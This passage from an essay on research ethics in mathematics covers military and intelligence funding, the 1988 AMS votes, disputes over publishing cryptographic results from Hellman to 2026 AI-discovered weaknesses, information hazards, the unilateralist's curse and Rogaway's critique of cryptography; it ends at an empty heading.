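Browder's condition was that there should be no strings attached. Researchers often take the label "basic research" as a sign that there are none. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined how the US Defense Department uses the label. They started with 46,175 calls for research proposals from a public government database, kept the 9,292 from the department, and then kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

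They made the collection searchable, grouped calls that the department reissued under nearly the same title each year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. These tools helped them choose documents to read closely. They focused on three long-running programmes that the department classes as basic research.

They found that officials often attached military aims to research they called basic. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" work and defines basic research as having no specific applications in mind. But the work must also relate to "long-term national security needs", and one of the programme's listed aims is to train students for the defence workforce. The Army Research Office asked historically black colleges for research on laser sensing and suggested it could help aim artillery. Other calls hardly distinguished between basic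 and applied research.

The fellowship's topics changed with the department's interests. In 2016 its neuroscience section included brain-machine links that might help soldiers recover from brain injuries. In later calls, the links were meant to connect soldiers to AI systems. Officials were slow to accept deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. In 2017 and 2018 they complained of its "crippling fragility", and some calls ruled it out. By the early 2020s they were treating military AI as inevitable, though they still listed its faults.

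Widder and colleagues conclude that the label lets researchers avoid moral questions about the uses of their work. They also think it draws researchers into seeing problems as the department does, because applicants write what they expect the reviewers to want. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A funding call shows what officials hoped for, but not what anyone did with the money, and the team read selected documents closely and did not measure how common such language is.

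Military language can also be a formality. Since 1969, when Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research related to its mission, officials have had good reason to mention soldiers in every call for proposals. Hirsch once travelled to Germany on military orders to proceed to Bonn and discuss topology with a professor there, which he did. To find out whether the calls change the research, someone would have to compare what the same people worked on under military and civilian grants.

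Still, if an applicant has read in the call for proposals that her sensing method might help aim artillery, she can hardly claim she didn't know about that use.

### The votes of 1988

Thurston and others wanted mathematicians to decide together about military funding. In 1986 they drafted two motions for the American Mathematical Society, one against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and one about military funding in general, and more than 400 people co-sponsored them. They did not tell members to refuse grants in either motion. The society's science policy committee had meanwhile proposed a statement that the society did not discourage members from joining any federal research programme, according to the American Mathematical Society's *January 1987 Council Minutes* (1987).

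Shulman's *Math Society to Vote on Military Funds* reports that the American Mathematical Society then added three motions and put all five to its 20,000 members by post. The society's *April 1988 Council Minutes* (1988) record 7,075 ballots, a turnout of about 35 per cent.

| Motion | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Lend no support to SDI | 4,034 (57%) | 2,293 | 719 |
| II. Try to increase the non-military share of funding | 5,193 (74%) | 1,317 | 539 |
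| III. Fund more individual researchers | 6,278 (89%) | 298 | 469 |
| IV. Fund a balanced proportion of basic research | 6,355 (90%) | 304 | 385 |
| V. Invite proposals openly and have experts review them | 6,192 (88%) | 257 | 590 |

The American Mathematical Society (1991) later reprinted the full texts, which give different reasons for the first two motions. Motion I called SDI unworkable and "dangerously destabilizing", and objected that universities and professional bodies gave it "a spurious scientific legitimacy". This is Grothendieck's argument about respectability. The motion also barred the society's representatives from seeking SDI money or acting as go-betweens for it. Motion II said that military money was narrowly targeted and tended to bypass expert review, which might "skew and ultimately injure mathematics". This appeal to the interests of mathematics passed by a larger margin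 than Motion I's warning of danger to the world.

The society kept to Motion I, which only required it to refrain from acting, but Motion II was much harder to carry out. By 1991 Browder, who had defended military grants at the panel, had served as the society's president and had to report on the results. His report, in the American Mathematical Society's *Minutes of the Council* (1991), describes lobbying for a larger NSF budget but gives no evidence that the military share had fallen. Some defence programme officers had become unfriendly towards the society, and a substantial number of members, mostly applied mathematicians, had resigned in protest.

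Browder also pointed out that, under a 1990 budget agreement, Congress could use money saved on defence only to reduce the deficit, not to fund civilian programmes, for the next few years. A mathematician who refused a military grant in those years could not expect the NSF to get the money instead. This supports Browder's case for taking military money, at least where the research was harmless and would not otherwise be done.

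### The spy agencies after 2013

The argument returned in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) and its British partner, GCHQ. Later reports based on the leak alleged that the NSA had also worked to weaken encryption standards. Both agencies had close ties with mathematics departments. The NSA employed a great many mathematicians and gave research grants that the American Mathematical Society helped review. GCHQ paid for the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, whose researchers spent half their time on secret work and half on mathematics they chose themselves.

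Tom Leinster, a mathematician at Edinburgh, argued in *New Scientist* and the London Mathematical Society's newsletter in 2014 that his colleagues should at least discuss whether to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that they could refuse. Alexander Beilinson, at Chicago, wanted the American Mathematical Society to cut all ties with the NSA. He hoped that working there would become socially unacceptable, as working for the KGB had been for many people in the Soviet Union.

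Michael Harris helped to organise a series of replies in the American society's *Notices*. Keith Devlin, who had worked on an intelligence project after the attacks of September 2001, felt betrayed and said he would not work with the agencies again as things stood. Richard George, who had spent his career at the NSA, defended his former colleagues. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, its director of research, called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting a random-number standard after outside researchers showed that it could contain a secret back door. Critics noticed that he did not say whether the NSA had put one there. (The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway drew a broader lesson, that his whole field should reconsider what it works on.)

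The society did not cut its ties. The Just Mathematics Collective, which had defended the boycott of police work, later made the same demand and also asked mathematicians to refuse the agency's grants and jobs and to stop helping it recruit.

Grants and jobs raise different problems, though. An NSA grant for open work in number theory is much like the money at the IHES, and the main objections to it concern respectability and dependence. A mathematician who takes a secret job gives the agency her skill directly, may not know what her work is for, and cannot publish a complaint. The agency could easily give a refused grant to someone else, but good mathematicians would be harder to replace, so boycotting its jobs would probably put more pressure on it than boycotting its grants.

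## Should a dangerous result be published?

A mathematician who takes neither grants nor a job from the NSA may still prove something the agency would rather keep secret, and she then has to decide whether to publish it. Academic cryptographers first faced this decision in the 1970s, when they began to design ciphers that the NSA might not be able to break.

### The letter to the IEEE

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warned the institute that its journals and meetings might be breaking the law on arms exports. The IEEE had published work by Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key ciphers, and Hellman's group was due to speak at one of its symposiums that October. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," Meyer wrote. He gave only his home address, but reporters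 from *Science* found that he worked for the National Security Agency.

Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice about publishing. Hellman conceded that secrecy about ciphers had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that businesses and citizens now needed good ciphers because so much information was moving onto computers. He had also tried not to interfere with the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid. The lawyer thought it was legal to publish, but added that if a court disagreed, Stanford could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him.

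The lawyer advised two of Hellman's students not to present their papers themselves, since a long court case would be harder on a young researcher than on a tenured professor. They stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government did nothing.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) concluded in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* that Meyer had acted on his own. It also found that the federal rules on ciphers were so vague that the uncertainty hindered research. Hellman's experience supports this finding, since he could hardly weigh the danger of publishing when the only people who knew the danger refused to describe it.

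### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The government had clearer power over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the office gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they had planned to sell. After protests and extensive press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

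The NSA also reviewed grant proposals on ciphers for the National Science Foundation. In 1980 it objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, and suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. The foundation funded them anyway, after adding a clause to Adleman's grant that let officials review sensitive results for up to sixty days before publication. But even the NSA's experts could fail to see what a general proposal would lead to. They had approved an earlier one from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal history, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

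Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in the week of Meyer's letter, first sought a law restricting research on ciphers. His bill was "dead on arrival", according to the internal history. In a 1979 speech he appealed to researchers directly, warning that open discussion of ciphers could damage American intelligence. The American Council on Education then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer.

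In 1981 the group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary scheme, which worked as follows:

1. The NSA invited authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal.
2. It returned each paper promptly with any changes or delays it wanted, and explained them as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
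4. Authors and journals were free to ignore the advice, or not to take part at all.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for controls.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under a voluntary scheme. It raised concerns about two, and resolved both to the authors' satisfaction. This suggests that very little academic work worried the agency, but it doesn't show that the scheme would have stopped a dangerous paper, since an author determined to publish one could have chosen not to submit it for review. NSA officials also feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through this way.

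The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as people found more and more uses for ciphers. He also said that foreign governments had taken up the new ciphers much more slowly than he had feared, and that today he would ask how quickly researchers could make good ciphers available to protect companies. So Davida's second fear didn't come true, and Inman came to agree with Hellman on the main question.

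### The exemption for fundamental research

Wallerstein wrote his history for a National Academies panel, which concluded in 1982 that most university research should stay open. In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which says that the results of *fundamental research* should remain unrestricted as far as possible. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, if the government needs to keep federally funded research secret, it should classify the work rather than use some vaguer kind of pressure.

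This definition depends on how researchers share their results, not on what the results could do. Officials therefore don't have to predict a theorem's uses, and their handling of Rivest had shown that they couldn't. But a dangerous theorem also gets the same protection as a harmless one. American export rules contain a similar exemption, which researchers generally lose if they accept limits on publication. An author who withholds a result for safety may therefore lose some legal protection against government control.

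### Four results from 2026

The question of what to publish became much more pressing in 2026, when AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic began producing important results about the difficulty of mathematical problems. The companies released four of these in very different ways. The results appear here in order from the most general to the closest to practical use.

| Result | What it concerns | Who relied on it | How the companies released it |
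|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | A large class of logic problems | Theorists | OpenAI published the whole proof |
| Lattice results, 30 November | Part of the mathematics behind new ciphers | Designers and users of those ciphers | Anthropic showed it to cryptographers, then published it |
| Attack on HAWK, July | One proposed digital signature scheme | Nobody yet | Anthropic told HAWK's authors in June, then published it |
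| Undisclosed weaknesses, 5 December | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government and withheld the methods |

OpenAI released the October proof together with a version that the proof-checking program Lean had verified. The Chinese newspaper article *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that the company asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the work of understanding and releasing its model's result. Williams brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team delayed publication to prepare a clearer one. Cryptographers usually delay publication for a different reason, to keep an attack from criminals.

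Within days, two other computer scientists posted simpler proofs and Anthropic released its own, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. By then, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the result.

HAWK was a candidate for a future cryptographic standard meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic shared an attack on it with its designers about a month before the public, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed attacks like this one because the people who choose the standards are still comparing many candidates. The designers lose a few years of work if a weakness is found now, but finding it after adoption could expose everyone who relied on the scheme.

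The most general of the four results was the least dangerous. A theorem becomes dangerous when someone can apply it to a system that people depend on.

### A lost assumption and a broken cipher

The October result refuted an assumption about how hard a puzzle called 3-SAT is to solve, but it didn't break any cipher. The puzzle has a row of on–off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and each extra switch doubles the number.

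People can rewrite many practical problems in this form, including the problem of finding a cipher's key. Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured that the work always grows exponentially. More precisely, for n switches, every method needs at least about

2<sup>cn</sup> steps

for some fixed number c greater than zero. OpenAI's method needs roughly

2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup> steps

where O hides a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √log n eventually shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for very large n the exponent falls below cn whatever c is. That refutes the hypothesis.

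But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the hidden constant, it is about 1.05 for 1,000 switches, so there is no saving. For 2<sup>100</sup> switches, a number with 31 digits, it is still 0.66. From the paper's own settings, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every possibility until a puzzle has 2<sup>131,071</sup> switches and rules. The observable universe has about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms, so on any puzzle that fits in a computer the new method is no better than exhaustive search.

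Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he expects the method never to beat the programs engineers already use for these puzzles. The main loss was to theory, because many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis. Those proofs no longer support their conclusions, although the conclusions may still be true.

A hardness assumption is usually a claim about how the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger, but a cipher uses a problem of one particular size. Disproving the assumption may therefore not break the cipher, because attackers need a method that works at that size on computers they can afford. Conversely, SIKE is broken even though the general problem of finding a route between two elliptic curves still seems hard.

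HAWK falls between these cases. Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the number of bits of security. Each bit doubles the work, so losing half the bits makes an attack far easier. An attacker who can make a trillion guesses a second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try every possibility at 128 bits of security, but only seven months at 64 bits.

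The November results concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New ciphers designed to resist quantum computers depend on how hard it is to find certain points in them. Anthropic described an attack on some structured lattices that would need a vast quantum computer. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, reports that a group of leading cryptographers reviewed the attack and found that it would take more computation than attacks already known against the current standards. The attack therefore weakened an assumption slightly without endangering anybody's messages.

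Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) describe the December weaknesses as flaws in the underlying mathematics of some cryptography now in use. They say that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's new quantum-resistant standards. They have not named the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have a practical attack or something closer to the HAWK result.

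### Whether to slow the research itself

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Turing Award, wants careful disclosure but no slowing of research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she accepts that researchers should warn the right people first when a discovery threatens a cipher in use, because repairs take time. But she argues that people trust modern ciphers because experts have openly attacked them for decades and failed. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so slowing honest research won't stop an adversary from making them. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which she discloses. Her argument would be just as good without it.)

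*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The sources said the agency was also considering rules that would require AI industry researchers to hold security clearances for sensitive work on ciphers, make companies limit what their customers could do with AI in this field, and give the agency a first look at any significant finding.

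VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports the request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA has disputed the claim that it asked for a pause.

There is a reasonable case for a pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would keep spies from stealing attacks that nobody had yet found. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to decide who sees what in this area. If defenders need a year to replace a cipher, even a few months without a better attack on it might be worthwhile.

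But the companies' rivals don't have to pause. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, a pause of a few months would use up most of the lead and delay American defenders in learning about new weaknesses. Davida kept the right to read his own patent application, but the other source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

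A short pause while a company improves its security seems defensible, but an open-ended one does not, unless officials have some evidence that other countries are not making the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately within a few months of each other, which suggests that a third group could find them too.

### Who should hold the secret?

Even people who want the methods kept secret might not want only two companies and one government to know them. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), officials announced on 2 December that AI companies had found weaknesses but did not say where. Experts tried to guess the location from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out, and some passed on tips from anonymous sources. Soghoian understands that academic cryptographers who knew more had promised to keep quiet.

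Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, worries most about what people will do out of fear. Organisations that replace their encryption in a hurry will spend more and make more mistakes than those with time to plan and test, and a botched change can bring down an important system. This harm is easy to overlook because a hospital that loses access to its records during a rushed upgrade will not be counted among the victims of cyberattacks.

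He also doubts that the NSA should be the government's main voice on the subject. The agency breaks other people's ciphers as well as protecting American ones, so it can gain from a weakness that stays secret. Its record gives some reason for caution. In the 1970s it helped shape the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM designed and banks used widely. The Senate committee found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was good enough. Documents declassified later show that the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and compromised with IBM on 56. Losing eight bits made the cipher 256 times quicker to break by trying every key.

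The companies also benefit when people think their models are powerful, and they already keep much of their AI research from competitors. This doesn't show that they are wrong to withhold these methods, but nobody outside the small group can check their statement that the public faces no immediate threat. People in other countries rely on the same ciphers and have no say. Soghoian suggests briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak. They could confirm how serious the problem is, and which systems to replace first, without revealing how an attack works.

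### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a name to true information that does harm by spreading. In a 2011 paper he defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises when people share, or might share, true information that could cause harm or help someone to cause it. He separated several kinds, three of which matter here:

- **Data hazards** come from specific details. The genome of a deadly virus is one, and so is a working program that breaks a cipher.
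- **Idea hazards** come from a general idea, even without the details. Knowing that a chain reaction could power a bomb was dangerous before anyone had designed one.
- **Attention hazards** come from pointing at something. A government that publicly worries about one kind of weapon may persuade its enemies to try it.

Anthropic and OpenAI avoided most of the data hazard by withholding their methods. They could not warn the public without creating the other two hazards, because other people now know that weaknesses exist and that AI systems of roughly the current strength can find them. Such knowledge matters a lot in mathematics, where researchers often give up on a problem because they don't know whether it has a solution.

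A possible example came in March 2026, when Google's quantum computing team announced a large improvement in a possible future attack on one type of cipher but kept the method hidden. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* reports that outsiders had worked it out by June. Amateurs were also using AI to look for further improvements, helped by a public program that checked whether each proposal was valid. The report is thin evidence, but it makes sense that a problem known to have a solution, with an automatic checker, would suit an AI system very well.

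Warning people about an attack without publishing the method can still be the right choice, because few organisations would replace their ciphers without a warning. But the warning starts a race between people making repairs and people trying to rediscover the attack, so whoever gives it ought to have a plan for the repairs.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups make the same discovery, each can publish it without asking the others. If each group acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and called it the *unilateralist's curse*.

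Suppose five groups find the same attack, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group is fairly sensible, with only a 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. If the groups voted and followed the majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is only about 6 per cent. Bostrom and his colleagues therefore recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others think, or would think. A group that cannot consult anyone can set itself a stricter standard. To bring the overall risk in this example down to 20 per cent, each group would have to cut its own chance of a mistake to about 4 per cent.

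Giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose instead that publishing would do more good than harm, and each group has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks publication is again about 67 per cent. An agency that saw every finding first and could stop any of them could make this mistake often. Nobody outside it would notice, because the public wouldn't know the blocked papers existed.

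The example also assumes that the groups' mistakes are independent. The groups may all lean towards publishing, since researchers get credit for what they publish. Hellman later admitted to Corrigan-Gibbs that in the 1970s he had listened to his ego instead of trying to work out what was right. He had seen a chance to have more influence on society than he would ever have again. His decision still turned out well, by Inman's later account as well as his own. But if five authors all have the same reason to be optimistic, a vote among them is much less useful than the 6 per cent figure suggests. The voters should include people who get no credit for publishing, such as the engineers who will have to replace the cipher.

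### A theorem has no vendor

*Coordinated disclosure* means telling those who can repair a weakness before telling the public. It works well for software. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser tells the company that makes it, and the two usually agree on a deadline, often 90 days. The company releases a fix, and the researcher then publishes. The deadline pressures a company that would prefer to do nothing.

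A theorem cannot be reported to a vendor and patched the way a software flaw can. If there is a fast way to factor whole numbers, no engineer can make it slower. Kani did not even have anyone to warn.

Still, people can repair the things that depend on a theorem. HAWK's designers filled the role of a vendor, and a month's notice was plenty because nobody was using the scheme. For the lattice results, Anthropic consulted several cryptographers in November, and the review group published its assessment as the results came out, so readers learned straight away that the standards were safe. Even so, Knodel describes how the group's website fed rumours that something terrible had happened when it appeared with a promise of a statement to come. Setting up the group before there was anything to review could have prevented some of this.

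The December weaknesses are much harder to handle, because repairing them means moving much of the internet to different ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and many organisations with older equipment will take longer. A 90-day deadline would be reckless, but the secret may not last until the repairs are finished. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that someone hostile finds the same weakness, the chance that nobody does in three years is 0.98<sup>36</sup>, or about 48 per cent. If the monthly chance is 5 per cent, it falls to about 16 per cent.

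The companies were probably right to tell the government first and hold back the methods, but they should not treat secrecy as a substitute for repairs. They have given no date for publishing the methods and no conditions for deciding when publishing them would be safe. Without either, they face little of the pressure a deadline normally creates, and other cryptographers can't check whether the replacement ciphers have a related weakness.

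Coordinated disclosure also requires a safe replacement for whatever is broken. The ciphers with the December weaknesses can be replaced because the new standards depend on different mathematics. A practical method for solving 3-SAT quickly would threaten the replacements too. Its benefits might also be smaller than people once expected. Fortnow asks what such a method would now let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they could not already do with AI and other existing tools. Its discoverer could warn governments and banks, but the only ciphers certain to survive would be ones like the one-time pad, in which the key is random, as long as the message and never reused, and people would have to deliver the keys by hand.

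## Can researchers steer a general tool towards good uses?

A cryptographer chooses which problem to work on before she decides whether to publish the result. Phillip Rogaway made the best-known case for using that first choice to do good, in a December 2015 lecture to fellow cryptographers in Auckland and an accompanying essay, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015).

Rogaway was responding to Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance. He thought cryptographers had failed badly if ordinary people still had almost no privacy when they communicated electronically. He found that most of his colleagues didn't think the leaks had anything to do with them.

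### Choosing a problem and choosing whom to strengthen

Rogaway's main claim is that cryptography "rearranges power", because it affects who can read, hide or alter what. A researcher who picks a problem therefore also picks whom to strengthen, even if she has no interest in politics. He calls this implicit politics, and contrasts it with overt politics such as campaigning. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did both, by working on the atomic bomb and by helping Bertrand Russell launch the Russell–Einstein manifesto in 1955. Rogaway points out that Rotblat's work would have been political even if he had never campaigned.

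According to Rogaway, the atomic bomb, the Nuremberg trials and the environmental movement persuaded scientists after 1945 that they were responsible for the effects of their work. The Nuremberg judges rejected the excuse of following orders, and the environmental movement grew after Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, her book about pesticides, in 1962. Engineering societies then wrote this responsibility into their codes of ethics.

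He doubts that many scientists took it to heart. American weapons companies never had trouble recruiting them, and one applicant for a job in his department told him, "I am a body without a soul." He mostly blames technological optimism, because people who believe technology always improves life have no reason to ask which technology they should work on.

Douglas asks scientists not to be reckless or negligent. Rogaway thinks they must also try to do good, because their work changes society, the public pays for much of it, and outsiders can't judge it without their help. Even if he is right, it's unclear how much good each scientist has to do.

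### Two problems in cryptography

Before Alice can send Bob a secret message with a cipher like RSA, she needs his public key and has to be sure it is his. *Identity-based encryption* lets her use his email address as the key instead. But Bob can't make the matching secret key himself, so a central authority makes it for him. Because the authority can make everybody's secret keys, it can read everybody's messages, and so can a government that forces it to cooperate. This might suit a company that wants access to its employees' email, but it is dangerous for a dissident.

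Rogaway would rather people worked on how Alice and Bob can exchange messages through a server they don't trust without revealing to it that they are in contact. Alice can leave an encrypted message of standard length on the server. But if Bob asks for message number 3, the server can link him to whoever left it. He could download every message and keep only his own, but with millions of users this would be far too slow.

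Cryptographers have known since 1995 how to get round this if two servers hold copies of the same messages and don't communicate with each other. Suppose there are four messages, written as the numbers 5, 8, 2 and 9, and Bob wants the third.

1. He picks some of the four at random, say the first and the fourth, and asks server A for their total, which is 14.
2. He asks server B for the total of the same messages plus the third, which is 16. (If his random choice had already included the third, he would leave it out here instead.)
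3. He subtracts 14 from 16 and gets 2.

Each server receives a random selection, so neither selection alone reveals which message he wanted. Rogaway and his colleagues were trying to get a similar result with a single untrusted server, which is harder.

A talented student could do good mathematics on either problem, but they differ in who holds the keys, and anyone can see that from the design before a company builds it. Rogaway accepts that several authorities could share the master key in identity-based encryption, so that none could read messages alone. The cryptographer alinush, in *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, mentions another good use, hiding orders on a cryptocurrency exchange until other traders can no longer jump in ahead of them. So researchers can change whom a design favours, although Rogaway thinks most technologies keep their original tendency.

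### The research that Rogaway criticises

Rogaway applies the same test to two more fashionable subjects. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to a database's answers so that nobody can tell whether any one person's data is in it. He objects that it treats the database's owner as honest and the people who query it as the threat, when the owner is often the greater danger. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, told him that people could instead keep their own data and compute the answers jointly. Rogaway predicted that organisations would almost always prefer to hold the data themselves. He was partly right. The US Census Bureau held the data itself for the 2020 census, but Google and Apple have collected some statistics by adding the noise on each person's own device.

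Fully homomorphic encryption lets a company compute with a customer's data while the data stays encrypted. In 2015 Rogaway thought it was too speculative to count as progress on privacy. He worried that it drew money and students away from more useful work and gave intelligence agencies political cover. An official at the Pentagon's research agency had already imagined the government collecting everyone's data in encrypted form and searching it with a court's permission. Since 2024, Apple has used a form of homomorphic encryption to let an iPhone look up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the server. If all cryptographers had taken Rogaway's advice in 2015, this feature might have arrived later.

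He also complains that much academic cryptography helps neither commerce nor privacy and mainly interests other cryptographers. An NSA official who attended a major conference in 1992 reported, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes."

### What he asks researchers to do

Rogaway wants cryptographers to write fewer papers and choose problems whose solutions would make mass surveillance more expensive. One of his own projects uses a secret key so large, perhaps a terabyte, that a spy who broke into the computer could not copy it all out unnoticed. For each message, the computer reads bits from random places in the large key and turns them into a short key of ordinary length. Rogaway reports that about 820 places are enough for 128-bit security, even if the spy has stolen half as much information as the large key contains.

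He asks his colleagues to use privacy software themselves and to learn about the systems around a cipher, since an attacker can often bypass the cipher. He also wants them to build free public services, beginning with better Wikipedia pages on cryptography, and to stop drawing adversaries as little devils with pitchforks. A cryptographer who instead pictures a spy agency with a budget of billions will probably choose different problems.

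Rogaway's advice to think twice before taking Defense Department money is harder to follow. He counted by hand the papers at the field's main American conference that acknowledged outside American funding. The share that named the Defense Department rose from under 15 per cent in 2000–2010 to 65 per cent in 2012–2015. Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Study group* (2016) remarks that his advice may sound "easier said than done" to people who are not yet established. Alinush adds that most people depend on an employer and have more immediate duties to their families, and suggests cryptocurrency companies as another source of funding, since they paid for much of the recent progress on zero-knowledge proofs. Rogaway would probably not welcome this suggestion, since in an interview with Con Diaz (2024), *Oral History Interview with Phillip Rogaway*, he complained of colleagues who hoped to get rich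 from "fanciful stories about cryptocurrency and blockchains".

### Replies to Rogaway

William Gasarch, who tends to agree with Rogaway, raised two doubts in *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He suggested that computer security might have failed rather than cryptography, or that cryptographers might have done good work that nobody was using. One could also say that the field is more varied than Rogaway makes it sound, since Rogaway names more than a dozen cryptographers who work on practical privacy and a conference devoted to it.

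Rogaway argues that privacy research has split off from the mainstream and suffered for it. In 1981 David Chaum proposed a way to hide who is emailing whom, and in 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a rigorous definition of secure encryption. Each paper has about 4,000 citations. Rogaway listed the ten most-cited papers that cite each one, and found that the two lists had no journal or conference in common. Twenty papers is a small sample. The stronger evidence is that nobody published a rigorous definition of security for Chaum's system until 2003, although Rogaway thinks this was easier than other tasks that cryptographers took up quickly.

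A second objection is that strong ciphers protect criminals too. James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued that encryption was upsetting the balance between privacy, which benefits individuals, and security, which benefits everyone. Rogaway replies that privacy benefits everyone as well, because dissidents and journalists can't work if the state watches them. He points out that the FBI used secret recordings to try to drive Martin Luther King to suicide.

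When the FBI wanted Apple's help to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to a terrorist in San Bernardino, California, a commenter on Gasarch's post supposed that the FBI could break into such a phone for $1 million without Apple, or for $100 with its help. A budget of $100 million would then pay for 100 phones at the higher price and a million at the lower one. At the higher price, the police could investigate a few serious suspects but couldn't search everybody. The FBI soon got in without Apple by paying an outside firm a reported $900,000. This is a good argument against mass surveillance, but it doesn't help victims of ordinary crimes, because no police force will spend $900,000 on a burglary.

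Others worry that research led by politics will be worse research. The literary scholar Stanley Fish tells academics that their job is to interpret the world, not to change it. A commenter who largely agreed with Rogaway still thought academics should go in whatever direction they prefer, since it is so hard to tell what will lead to progress. Rogaway answers that scientists change the world whether they mean to or not, and that their choice of problems has never been purely scientific. A political reason for asking a question also doesn't make the proof less rigorous. The real danger is that a researcher who believes in a privacy tool will later find a flaw in it and not want to say so. Rogaway's view of code-breaking implies she should publish the flaw, since academics who break ciphers help people avoid unsafe ones.

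The last objection is Greaves's worry about cluelessness, that the effects of research are too uncertain to guide researchers' choices. Rogaway concedes that it can be impossible to foresee whether a line of work will do good or harm. But a researcher can still ask who will hold the keys, who will hold the data and who is paying. These questions can be answered for a messaging system. Fewer of them can be answered for a cipher that any system could use, and the question about keys doesn't apply to a theorem about whole numbers.

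Steering has worked best on specific products. A small group of privacy activists designed the protocol that WhatsApp had begun using to encrypt messages by February 2016, when a billion people used the app. They had to choose the problem, finish the software and persuade a large company to adopt it. Rogaway had much less success steering his whole field, and told Con Diaz that his essays and talks "never moved the needle".

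### Getting the order right

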